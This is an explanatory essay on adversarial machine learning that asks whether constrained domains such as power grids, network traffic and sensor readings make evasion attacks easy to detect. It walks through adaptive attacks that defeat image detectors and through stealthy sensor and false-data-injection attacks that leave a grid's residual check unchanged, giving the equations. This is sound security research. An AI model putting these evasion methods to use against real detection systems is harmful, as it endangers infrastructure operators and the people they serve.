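# Whether constrained input domains make adversarial inputs detectable

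## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a loan application into a decision, or a day's measurements into a weather forecast. An attacker can often make the output wrong by changing the input slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. Spam filters were among the early targets, in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, and research grew quickly afterwards.

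Much of that research used images, where an attacker can set any pixel to any colour and the result is still an image. Many other systems have much tighter constraints on their inputs. Voltages and currents in a power grid obey circuit laws, a network connection follows a protocol, and the fields of a loan record have to agree with one another. The claim examined here is that evasion attacks pose little threat to such systems, because a manipulated input will break some rule and a simple check will find it.

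The *input domain* of a system is the set of all its possible inputs, such as all images of a certain size or all network connections. A *constraint* is a rule that every genuine input satisfies, and a *valid input* satisfies all the constraints of its domain. An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output, and the *perturbation* is the difference between the altered input and the original.

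### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A harmful adversarial input breaks a constraint of its domain, or at least looks unlike normal data.
2. The defender knows the constraints and can check them.
3. Someone who reads the output would notice that it is wrong.

The conclusion is that attacks on such systems are easy to detect.

Research papers often make statements close to the first two premises. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against models that read database tables, notes that many attacks ignore the data's integrity rules and are therefore "easy to detect". *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies and concluded that automated systems or domain experts often detect rule-breaking perturbations easily. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues,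 2021) has the strongest wording. Its example is a network record that carries TCP flags, the control bits of one transport protocol, although the connection uses UDP, a protocol without such flags. No benign connection could produce that record, so a vigilant system could discard it as "manifestly adversarial". According to the paper, an adversarial input that a system can detect in this way poses no risk.

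This is correct, but it is weaker than it sounds. Premise 1 needs harmful inputs to break rules, and that does not follow from rule-breaking inputs being harmless. Sheatsley and colleagues do not confuse the two claims. In their tests, up to 82% of the inputs produced by standard attack algorithms broke a constraint, so at least 18% complied even though nobody had tried to make them comply. They then repaired the offending inputs, changing further values until each input satisfied the constraints or reached a fixed limit on changes. Papers with overlapping authors disagree about whether attacks survive such repairs. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust, while the 2021 paper found that they make valid attacks far harder to produce.

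Premises 1 and 2 together would be enough to detect an attack at the input, whatever the output looks like. Premise 3 would be enough by itself, since a person who recognises a false output does not need to know which measurement the attacker falsified. So to refute the conclusion, a critic has to produce an attack that passes the input checks and whose output the reader does not recognise as false.

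Premise 2 covers two kinds of detector. A *rule check* rejects any input that breaks a stated or learned constraint. An *anomaly detector* flags inputs unlike the normal data used to build it, even if they break no rule. The attacker may know about both. Circuit laws are in textbooks, and protocol standards are public. An *adaptive attack* is designed from the start to satisfy the constraints and evade the detector, while a *crude attack* ignores both.

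Premise 3 applies where a system has an *interpretable output*, meaning one that a person can judge directly, such as a diagnosis or a temperature forecast. A person can understand such an output without knowing whether it is false. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's forecasting model, in which subtle changes to the measurements are meant to produce heat waves, hurricanes or heavy rain in the forecast for a chosen place. Anyone can read a forecast of a heat wave on Thursday, but to recognise on Monday that it is false, the reader needs another source of information about Thursday.

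### Rules of the domain and reach of the attacker

Some constraints bound a single value, such as an age between 0 and 120 or a port number that is never negative. Others relate several values. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, the total debt in a credit record must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attacker can satisfy bounds by clipping each value to its range. Relations are harder to satisfy because changing one field requires changing another, and that second change may violate a third constraint or undo the effect on the model. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) treats both kinds in one framework, from simple bounds such as *x*ᵢ > 0 to non-linear relations such as *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ ≤ *x*ₖ. The attacker's task is then to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model err while satisfying every constraint.

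Limits on which values an attacker can change are separate from the constraints of the domain. Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) distinguish constrained adversaries from constrained domains, and impose both sets of limits at once. They list the round-trip time of a network packet among the features that an adversary may not control, since it depends on equipment along the route. Other experiments impose only one set of limits. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) freezes the features that an attacker cannot directly control, but allows a packet count that is not a whole number and does not enforce the relation between the bytes sent and the mean packet length. A rule check might well reject some of the resulting inputs.

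The distinction between the rules of a domain and limits on an attacker's access matters because a defender can check only the rules. If a system is protected because an attacker lacks access to some value, the defender has no rule to enforce, and the protection ends when the attacker gains access. These limits also vary by attacker, since an outsider and an employee with a password can access different values, while a law of physics applies to both.

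The attacker's knowledge is also separate from what he can write to. A *white-box attacker* knows the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues give him full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture, and they count adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker also knows the defences. A *black-box attacker* knows little or nothing of the internals. He may still be able to submit inputs and observe the answers, or he can build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real one. A *gray-box attacker* falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks assume a lot, but they are studied because they test a system against the worst case. If a system withstands only black-box attackers, its security depends on keeping its internals secret.

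### A room thermometer

Suppose a controller accepts thermometer readings only between 15 and 30 °C and starts a room's air conditioning at 25 °C or above. The room is at 22 °C. An attacker who controls the thermometer's signal reports 80 °C, and the range check rejects the reading. He then reports 26 °C, which the check accepts, and the air conditioning starts unnecessarily. The range check stopped the crude attack, but an attacker who knows the accepted range can evade the check by sending a false reading within that range.

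The owner now puts a second thermometer in the same room and adds a relation requiring the two readings to differ by at most 1 degree. If an attacker who controls only the first thermometer makes it read 26 while the second reads 22, the check rejects the pair. An attacker who controls both can set each to 26 and pass the same check.

An anomaly detector might still catch the attacker, because rooms do not warm by 4 degrees in a minute. He can avoid this by raising both readings slowly over the afternoon. The only remaining check is then a person who may feel that the room is cold, if anyone is there.

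### What has to be found out

The question can now be put exactly. Take a genuine input *x*. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of inputs that the attacker is able to put in its place, *V* the set of valid inputs, *U* the set of inputs that neither a detector nor a reader of the output would flag, and *H*(*x*) the set of inputs that would do harm if the system accepted them instead of *x*. The attacks that matter are those in

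*A*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *V* ∩ *U* ∩ *H*(*x*).

Is this set empty, small or large?

If the set is empty for every *x*, the claim is true of that system. If it is not, the number of members matters little, because an attacker needs only one and has algorithms to search for it. A set is small in a useful sense if it is empty for most genuine inputs, if its members are very hard to find, or if even the worst of them does little harm. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) measures this kind of harm in control engineering. It computes outer bounds on the states into which an undetected attacker could drive a physical system, and uses the size of that region to measure the attacker's impact.

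A constraint can expose an attack, prevent any attack from succeeding, or limit the damage. The two thermometers illustrate all three effects if the attacker controls only one of them. If he reports 26 °C when the room is at 22 °C, the constraint exposes the attack. It also prevents any attack from succeeding at that temperature, because the highest reading that passes is 23 °C and the air conditioning starts at 25 °C. When the room is at 24.2 °C, the constraint only limits the damage. He can report 25 °C, which is within the permitted difference, and the air conditioning starts 0.8 degrees too early, but he can never make it start more than 1 degree too early.

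Showing that no successful attack remains, so that *A*(*x*) is empty, takes a proof or a search designed to find its members. A common mistake is to treat evidence that a constraint exposes some attacks as sufficient, but a list of rejected attacks, however long, covers only the attacks that someone tried. Vassilev and colleagues remark that the field has a history of publishing defences tested against relatively weak adversaries and then broken by stronger attacks. Most of the failed defences for image models failed in this way, and rule checks can too.

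### False alarms

The owner of the two thermometers allows a difference of 1 degree because a much stricter limit would cause too many false alarms. If the limit were 0.1 degrees, the attacker could do almost nothing, but the alarm would ring all day. One thermometer hangs near the window and the other near a computer, so their genuine readings differ by more than 0.1 degrees. The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine inputs that a detector flags.

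A true constraint causes no false alarms, since every genuine input satisfies it by definition. But the defender works from a set of rules that an engineer wrote or a program extracted from data, and these rules may not match the true constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) describe the mismatch with two terms from logic. A rule set is *sound* if every input it accepts satisfies the true constraints, and *complete* if it accepts every input that satisfies them. False alarms come from rule sets that are not complete. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other. A rule set that rejects everything is sound, and an empty one, which accepts everything, is complete.

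A detection rate without a false alarm rate therefore means very little, as a detector that flags every input detects every attack. Even a false alarm rate that looks low can be ruinous if attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million are then intrusive, a share of 2 × 10⁻⁵. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

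P(intrusion | alarm) = (2 × 10⁻⁵ × *d*) / (2 × 10⁻⁵ × *d* + 0.99998 × *f*),

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 genuine records, about 66% of alarms are real. If the detector finds only 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%, which is not much of a drop. But if *f* rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expects that by then nobody will bother to respond.

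Axelsson acknowledges that these frequencies are assumptions, and at a site with more attacks, a larger share of alarms would be real. Still, the required false alarm rate is hard to meet. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most learned detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, with a rare exception at one in 1,000. On Axelsson's assumptions, a rate of one in 100 would mean about 500 false alarms for each real one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends that researchers report both *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, and *recall*, the share of attacks that the detector finds.

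Precision and recall are still measured on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack to evade the detector. In 2016 Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, demonstrated the difference on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their detector used a model of the system to predict the water's acidity and computed the *residual*, the difference between the sensor's measurement and the prediction. With alarm thresholds set for a false alarm probability of 0.01, the version that accumulated residuals over time detected 100% of the attacks in a first series. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who keeps the residual just below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by construction, and lowering the threshold does not raise it, because the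 attacker adjusts to the new threshold.

The threshold does affect how much an undetected attacker can achieve. Urbina and colleagues therefore replaced the detection rate with the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and plotted it against the expected time between false alarms. If the detector checks each residual separately and raises an alarm above a threshold *τ*, the attacker can misreport by *τ* at every step indefinitely. A detector with memory adds up the residuals, subtracting a small allowance *δ* each time so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. Once the running total reaches the threshold, the attacker can misreport by only *δ* per step. When the detector used a linear model of the plant, an attacker who controlled the acidity sensor could push the water below pH 5, where it damages membranes and pipes, within a four-minute attack. With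 the best non-linear model, this took more than five minutes, but the attacker would still succeed given enough time.

A tighter limit causes more false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets a stealthy attacker do more harm. An attack can stay hidden even when it sets off alarms. In the *hidden attacks* of *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), the attacker triggers alarms exactly as often as they occur in normal operation, so operators can't detect the attack from the alarm rate.

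How well a defender can limit an attack's impact without raising too many false alarms depends on the system. In another part of the treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues let the attacker under-report a tank's water level to make it overflow. With the memoryless detector, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and they caused many false alarms. The detector with memory could prevent an overflow at a setting that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, or eight to nine a day.

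## Images, where almost any input is valid

A digital photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, usually with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. That range is the only constraint, so a rule check accepts any altered image that stays within it. The defender has to rely on an anomaly detector, using some statistic that differs between genuine and altered images. Images are therefore a useful baseline for domains that do have rules. If constraints protect a system, attackers should have less success against it than against image classifiers.

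A convention among researchers limits the attacker here. He may change every pixel, but only so little that a person sees no difference from the original. Researchers measure the change by the largest change to any single value (the L∞ distance) or by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the L2 distance), and they call the permitted maximum ε. A common choice is an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. Someone who compared the picture with the classifier's label would still notice the error, but people use classifiers to avoid looking at every picture.

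### How an attack finds a perturbation

An image classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. In training, an algorithm measures the classifier's error with a loss function *J* and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each parameter of the model to reduce the error. An attacker runs the same calculation on different variables. He leaves the parameters alone and computes how *J* changes with each pixel. The simplest attack, the *fast method* in the terminology of Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, then takes a single step that increases the error:

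*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*)),

where *y* is the correct label and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the pixels. Every value moves by ε, up or down, whichever makes the error larger.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose each value is scaled from 0 to 1, and one unit of the network adds them up with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.02. This shows why a directed change can do harm when random noise of the same size does not, though researchers dispute whether it fully explains adversarial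 inputs.

Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the image back whenever it has moved more than ε from the original. With a random starting point, this is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Another family of attacks looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x*′),

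where ℓ falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class *t* overtakes the scores of all other classes, and a search over the constant *c* balances the two aims. All these attacks need the gradient. A black-box attacker has to compute it on his substitute model, but the result often deceives the real one too.

### A detector trained on attacks

Metzen and colleagues asked whether a second network could recognise perturbations that people can't see. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to 91.3% accuracy, froze it, and attacked every training image. Then they attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's inner layers and trained it to tell the original images from the altered ones.

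Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of genuine and altered images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that reduced it below 10%. A detector trained on the iterative attack also detected the weaker fast method, but one trained on the fast method did not detect the iterative attack. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the perturbations of these attacks must be regular enough for a network to learn.

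The same paper contains an adaptive attack. The attacker replaces the classifier's loss with a weighted sum,

(1 − σ) · *J*(classifier) + σ · *J*(detector),

and increases both at once, so that the classifier errs and the detector takes the image for genuine. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 the detector's accuracy fell almost to 50%, while the classifier was right on fewer than 30% of the images. Metzen and colleagues responded by training a new detector against this attacker, with a fresh σ drawn at random each time, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. That is better than guessing, but an accuracy of 70% on a balanced set means that the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 60%. The test also covered only one type of adaptive attack, the type used in the training, with changes of at most one brightness step.

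### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. Three use a second network. Three use principal component analysis, which re-expresses data as components ordered by how much they vary. Two compare the statistics of genuine and altered images, and the last two randomise the network or blur the image and check what happens to the label.

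Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three attackers. One does not know that a detector exists, another knows everything about it, and a third knows its type and how it was trained, but not its parameters. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the second of which contains small grey images of handwritten digits. The distances in the table are average L2 distances between the original and the altered image. Without any detector, the attack on MNIST needed a distance of 2.05.

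| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Detects 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% at a false alarm rate of 40% | Always succeeds; distance on MNIST 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Detects 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10 as above | Always succeeds; distance on MNIST 2.31 |
| Network that reads inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 28% | Succeeds; distance on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
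| Weight on the last principal components | Works on MNIST, no difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the first components |
| Classifier that sees only the first components | Not tested separately | Easier to attack than an ordinary unprotected network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage detects 62% on MNIST at a false alarm rate of 37% | No special attack needed |
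| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Finds no difference | No special attack needed |
| Density of similar training images | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; distance on MNIST 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random changes to the network | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distance 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Corrects 80% of the weakest attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with no extra distance |

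Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the attacker who did not know about the detectors. The inventors had mostly tested with the fast method and similar attacks, while Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for instance, found 99% of the simple attacks.

For the informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner changed the loss function. In the case of the density detector they simply added a term,

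‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · (ℓ(*x*′) + ℓ₂(*x*′)),

where ℓ₂ is positive as long as the image looks less typical than the median training image and zero afterwards. Descending this function produces an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector finds more normal than half the genuine ones. For detectors that are networks themselves, they merged the classifier and the detector into one imaginary classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". Its score is (*D* + 1) times the highest ordinary score, where *D* is positive when the detector would raise an alarm. The additional class therefore wins exactly when the detector objects. If the attacker gets the merged classifier to return his chosen class *t*, he has deceived both parts, and he can use the ordinary attack to do it.

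Carlini and Wagner counted five detectors that gave no protection against this attacker, three that gave a little, and two that helped only on simple data. On MNIST, the density detector forced changes large enough for people to begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the altered images were always indistinguishable from the originals, even with the random-network detector, which increased the distance between them about fivefold. Attackers without the detector's parameters did nearly as well. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built a detector on each half, and attacked one knowing only the other. Against the detector of Metzen and colleagues, adapted to MNIST, 84% of the altered images still worked, and 98% did when the attacker accepted 28% more distance from the originals.

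One of the failures is relevant to domains with rules, because the detector was indirectly checking an accidental constraint in MNIST. The detector looks at the last principal components, and it seemed to have found a real difference between genuine and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in a genuine image because MNIST digits sit in the centre of the grid. Ordinary attacks had made these pixels slightly positive. An attacker who knew about the constraint could leave the border alone and change only the remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector found no difference.

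The random-network detector came closest to succeeding. It runs the classifier many times with some units switched off at random and flags the input if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the detector's score was badly scaled for gradient descent, so they averaged the loss over several fixed versions of the network instead and reached 98% success.

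### Adaptive attacks since 2017

Researchers who propose a defence have an obvious reason to stop after one attempt to break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls on them to include an adaptive attack and to score each image by the most successful of many attacks. Adaptive tests became standard, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences of various types whose proposers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

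An attacker facing a detector must fool both the classifier and the detector with one limited change to the image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, noticed that attacks on a weighted sum of these goals often waste the permitted change by making the image far less suspicious than it needs to be to pass the detector, while the classifier still returns the correct label. The paper's method works on one goal at a time and removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other. The step against the classifier is therefore perpendicular to the detector's gradient, and vice versa.

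Bryniarski and colleagues tried this on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The detectors' own papers implied that attacks would succeed 2% to 13% of the time. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the new attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time at an L∞ limit of 0.01, and always at a limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Even with the threshold set to reject half of all genuine images, the detectors would have let through 62% to 98% of the attacks at the larger limit. The team had to rebuild one of the four detectors and replaced its final stage with a neural network, so that result applies to the detector's statistic rather than to the exact published system.

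Recent detectors do somewhat better. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trained several networks to imitate another one on genuine images only and used their disagreement to detect attacks. Against an attacker with full knowledge, his detector still worked on two of four image collections, but every detector he tested failed on the other two. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second classifier as a verifier, using attacks aimed at both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the first classifier's label. Between 51% and 58% of successful adversarial images got past the verifier, at a false alarm rate of about 5% and an L∞ limit of 8/255. Between 97% and 100% got past four older detection scores, each tested against an attack designed for it.

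The improvement came almost entirely from training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left that training out of a CIFAR-10 experiment, 99.8% of the attacks got through. The improvement also did not carry over to every type of perturbation. With an L2 limit of 3.0, about 95% of the attacks evaded the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. This may be partly because that limit is looser. A change of at most 8/255 to each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the L2 attacker could move an image further than any attacker in the training could. Even for L∞ attacks, the verifier detected only 22% to 29% at a false alarm rate of 1%. By Axelsson's arithmetic, the false alarm rate would have to be far lower than that wherever attacks are rare.

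Some detectors avoid the problem by looking at more than one image. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's answers, has to submit many similar images, and a system that stores past queries can detect the series. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks (2026)*, two standard black-box attacks never succeeded against the proposed detector, and an adaptive one succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. But an attacker who prepares the image on his own copy of the model submits it only once, so there is no series to detect.

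Breaking a new detector still takes expert work, which protects some systems in practice. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do that work by themselves. One agent broke 75% of simplified exercise defences but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures are from early 2025, so a defender would be unwise to rely on them now.

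### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, which researchers have tried to build for years with limited success. This is a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the long series of broken ones, which doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

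In his definition, a detector *f* takes an image and either returns a label or rejects the image. Let *x* be a genuine image with correct label *y*. The detector is robust on *x* up to distance ε if it returns *y* for *x*, and either returns *y* or rejects for every other image within distance ε of *x*. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

From *f*, Tramèr constructs a classifier *g* that never rejects. Given a received image *z*, which may be an altered version of *x*:

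1. Run the detector on *z*. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects *z*, search all images within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose *f* is robust on *x* up to ε and the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, giving *z*. Then *g* returns the correct label, *y*. If the detector accepts *z*, it must label it *y*, since *z* lies within ε of *x*. If it rejects *z*, the search will find an accepted image, because the detector accepts *x* and *x* lies within ε/2 of *z*. The search may find some other image *w* first, but the distance from *x* to *w* is at most the distance from *x* to *z* plus the distance from *z* to *w*, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since the detector is robust up to ε and has accepted *w*, it has labelled *w* correctly. The proof works for any measure of distance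 that satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The classifier *g* is far too slow to use because of its search. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Gradient descent might find an accepted image sooner, but it can get stuck at many points in a neural network, so it isn't guaranteed to find one.

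Tramèr argues that a robust classifier would be an achievement even if it were too slow to run, and that a robust detector would therefore be one too. His reason is that researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation when they use them. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a shortage of training data, and the classifier *g* needs no more data than the detector *f* did. Tramèr grants that this isn't proof, so the theorem leaves open that robust detectors exist. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers do, and he also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector robust up to ε. Apart from computing time, detection's only advantage is a factor of two in distance.

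Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so they were probably weaker than they seemed.

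### When few points in the ball are valid

The theorem holds for any domain with a suitable distance, including domains with strict constraints. The following account of what it implies for those domains is an inference from the theorem, not a result in Tramèr's paper.

Suppose a detector rejects every invalid input and passes the valid ones to an ordinary classifier. It is robust on *x* up to ε exactly when the classifier correctly labels *x* and every other valid input within ε. For images, that means every point within ε, so checking validity doesn't help. But if *x* is the only valid input within ε, the detector is robust on *x* whenever the classifier labels *x* correctly, with no special training. Tramèr's construction still yields a robust classifier in this case, but the result is unsurprising because the construction repairs the received input by finding the one valid input nearby.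 If the validity rules are simple, this may even be fast.

Tramèr compares his construction to error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages in a code differ in at least *k* places, changing fewer than *k* places can't turn one into another, so the receiver can detect the change. Pixel grids are a code with *k* = 1, which detects nothing. The credit record whose debts must add up has *k* = 2 for its three debt fields, since two of them can be changed together without breaking the rule.

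So the best theoretical reason for pessimism about image detectors does not carry over to constrained domains, where detection could be easy. Whether it is easy depends first on how much the attacker can change an input. The image literature uses a small ε so that the altered picture looks the same to a person, but people don't inspect meter readings that way. An attacker with access to a reading can change it by as much as he likes, so the relevant ball is *R*(*x*), the set of everything he can submit, which may contain valid inputs that are far apart.

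Whether adversarial inputs are detectable also depends on whether any valid input in the perturbation ball does harm. Even if one does, the attacker may have trouble finding it, because gradient descent moves in small steps and works badly where valid inputs are scattered, as in some network data. But when inputs are measurements that obey equations, the valid ones form a continuous surface, and the attacker can move along it in arbitrarily small steps.

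In some cases detection is impossible, whatever statistic the detector uses. Suppose that two genuine inputs have different correct outputs and that the attacker can turn the first into the second. To be robust on the second, a detector must accept it and return the output that is correct for it. But that output is wrong if the attacker made the input from the first one, so no detector that uses only the input can be robust on both. This happens with images only when the permitted change is very large. One of the detectors Tramèr reviewed was claimed to be robust on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. It is common with measurements. For example, two thermometers that an attacker has set to 26 °C give exactly the same readings as they would in a warm room.

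## Power grids and sensor readings that must obey circuit laws

An electricity grid's control centre receives readings from meters in substations. These include the power flowing along individual lines and the power entering or leaving the network at each node, or *bus*. Circuit laws tie the readings together, since power that enters at a bus has to leave it along the lines. Grids also have more meters than operators strictly need, so operators could calculate many of the readings from the others. A false reading should therefore contradict the rest, and power engineers have been publishing tests for such contradictions since at least 1970.

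### The test for bad readings

The control centre wants to know the *state* of the grid, a set of *n* numbers from which all the flows follow. In the simplest model, these numbers are the voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus relative to a reference bus. The power flowing from bus *i* to bus *j* is then

*P* = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / *X*,

where *X* is the reactance of the line, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current. It is a linear approximation to the AC model, which also includes voltage magnitudes and has non-linear equations.

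If there are *m* meters, the DC model can be written as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the state and *e* the meters' errors. The matrix *H* has a row for each meter, which gives the dependence of that reading on the state. Its entries follow from the layout of the grid and the properties of the lines.

*State estimation* means finding the state that fits the readings best. The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the model's predictions, and gives accurate meters more weight. The solution is

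*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*,

where *W* is a diagonal matrix of the reciprocals of the error variances. Operators use the estimate to work out what would happen if a generator or a line failed, and whether to change the output of a power station in advance.

The control centre uses the same calculation to detect bad readings. It raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors are normally distributed and each entry of the residual is divided by the standard deviation of its meter's errors, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Operators can therefore set τ to give a false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

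Suppose a grid has two state variables and three equally accurate meters, which measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. The true state is (2, 1), so without noise the readings are (2, 1, 1). An attacker adds 3 to the first reading, which gives (5, 1, 1). No state produces these readings, because 5 − 1 is not 1. The least-squares estimate is (4, 2), which would produce readings of (4, 2, 2). The residual is therefore (1, −1, −1), with a length of about 1.73. Unless the meters are very noisy, the control centre raises an alarm. It can't tell which reading is false, though, because all three residuals are equally large.

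### Changes that leave the residual alone

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked what an attacker could do if he knew *H*. Their answer is that he can choose any error *c* he would like to see in the estimate and add *a* = *Hc* to the readings. They called this a *false data injection attack*. The proof is short. Since the estimate depends linearly on the readings, adding *Hc* changes it by

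(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WHc* = *c*,

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The residual is the same as before, while the estimate is wrong by *c*.

In the example, an attacker who wants to raise the estimate of *x*₁ by 3 and leave *x*₂ unchanged chooses *c* = (3, 0) and adds *Hc* = (3, 0, 3). The readings become (5, 1, 4), the estimate is (5, 1), and the residual is zero. This attack is better hidden than the crude one and more effective. The crude attack raised the estimate of *x*₁ by only 2 and also changed the estimate of *x*₂, because least squares spread the contradiction over all the meters.

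Lowering the threshold or accumulating residuals over time doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual that the genuine readings would have left. The methods power engineers had developed for finding several related bad readings at once also miss the attack, because they search for bad readings only after the same test indicates that some exist.

### Which meters the attacker can write to

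The attack (3, 0, 3) requires access to the first and third meters. If the operators protect the third, the attacker can add (3, 3, 0) instead. The readings are then (5, 4, 1), which are consistent, and the estimate is (5, 4). He can still make the estimate of *x*₁ wrong by any amount, but only by changing the estimate of *x*₂ equally. If the operators also protect the second meter, he can no longer hide a change, because the second reading determines *x*₂, the third determines the difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂, and any change to the first contradicts them. The attacker knows *H* equally well in all three cases, so his ability to stay hidden depends on which meters he can alter as well as on what he knows.

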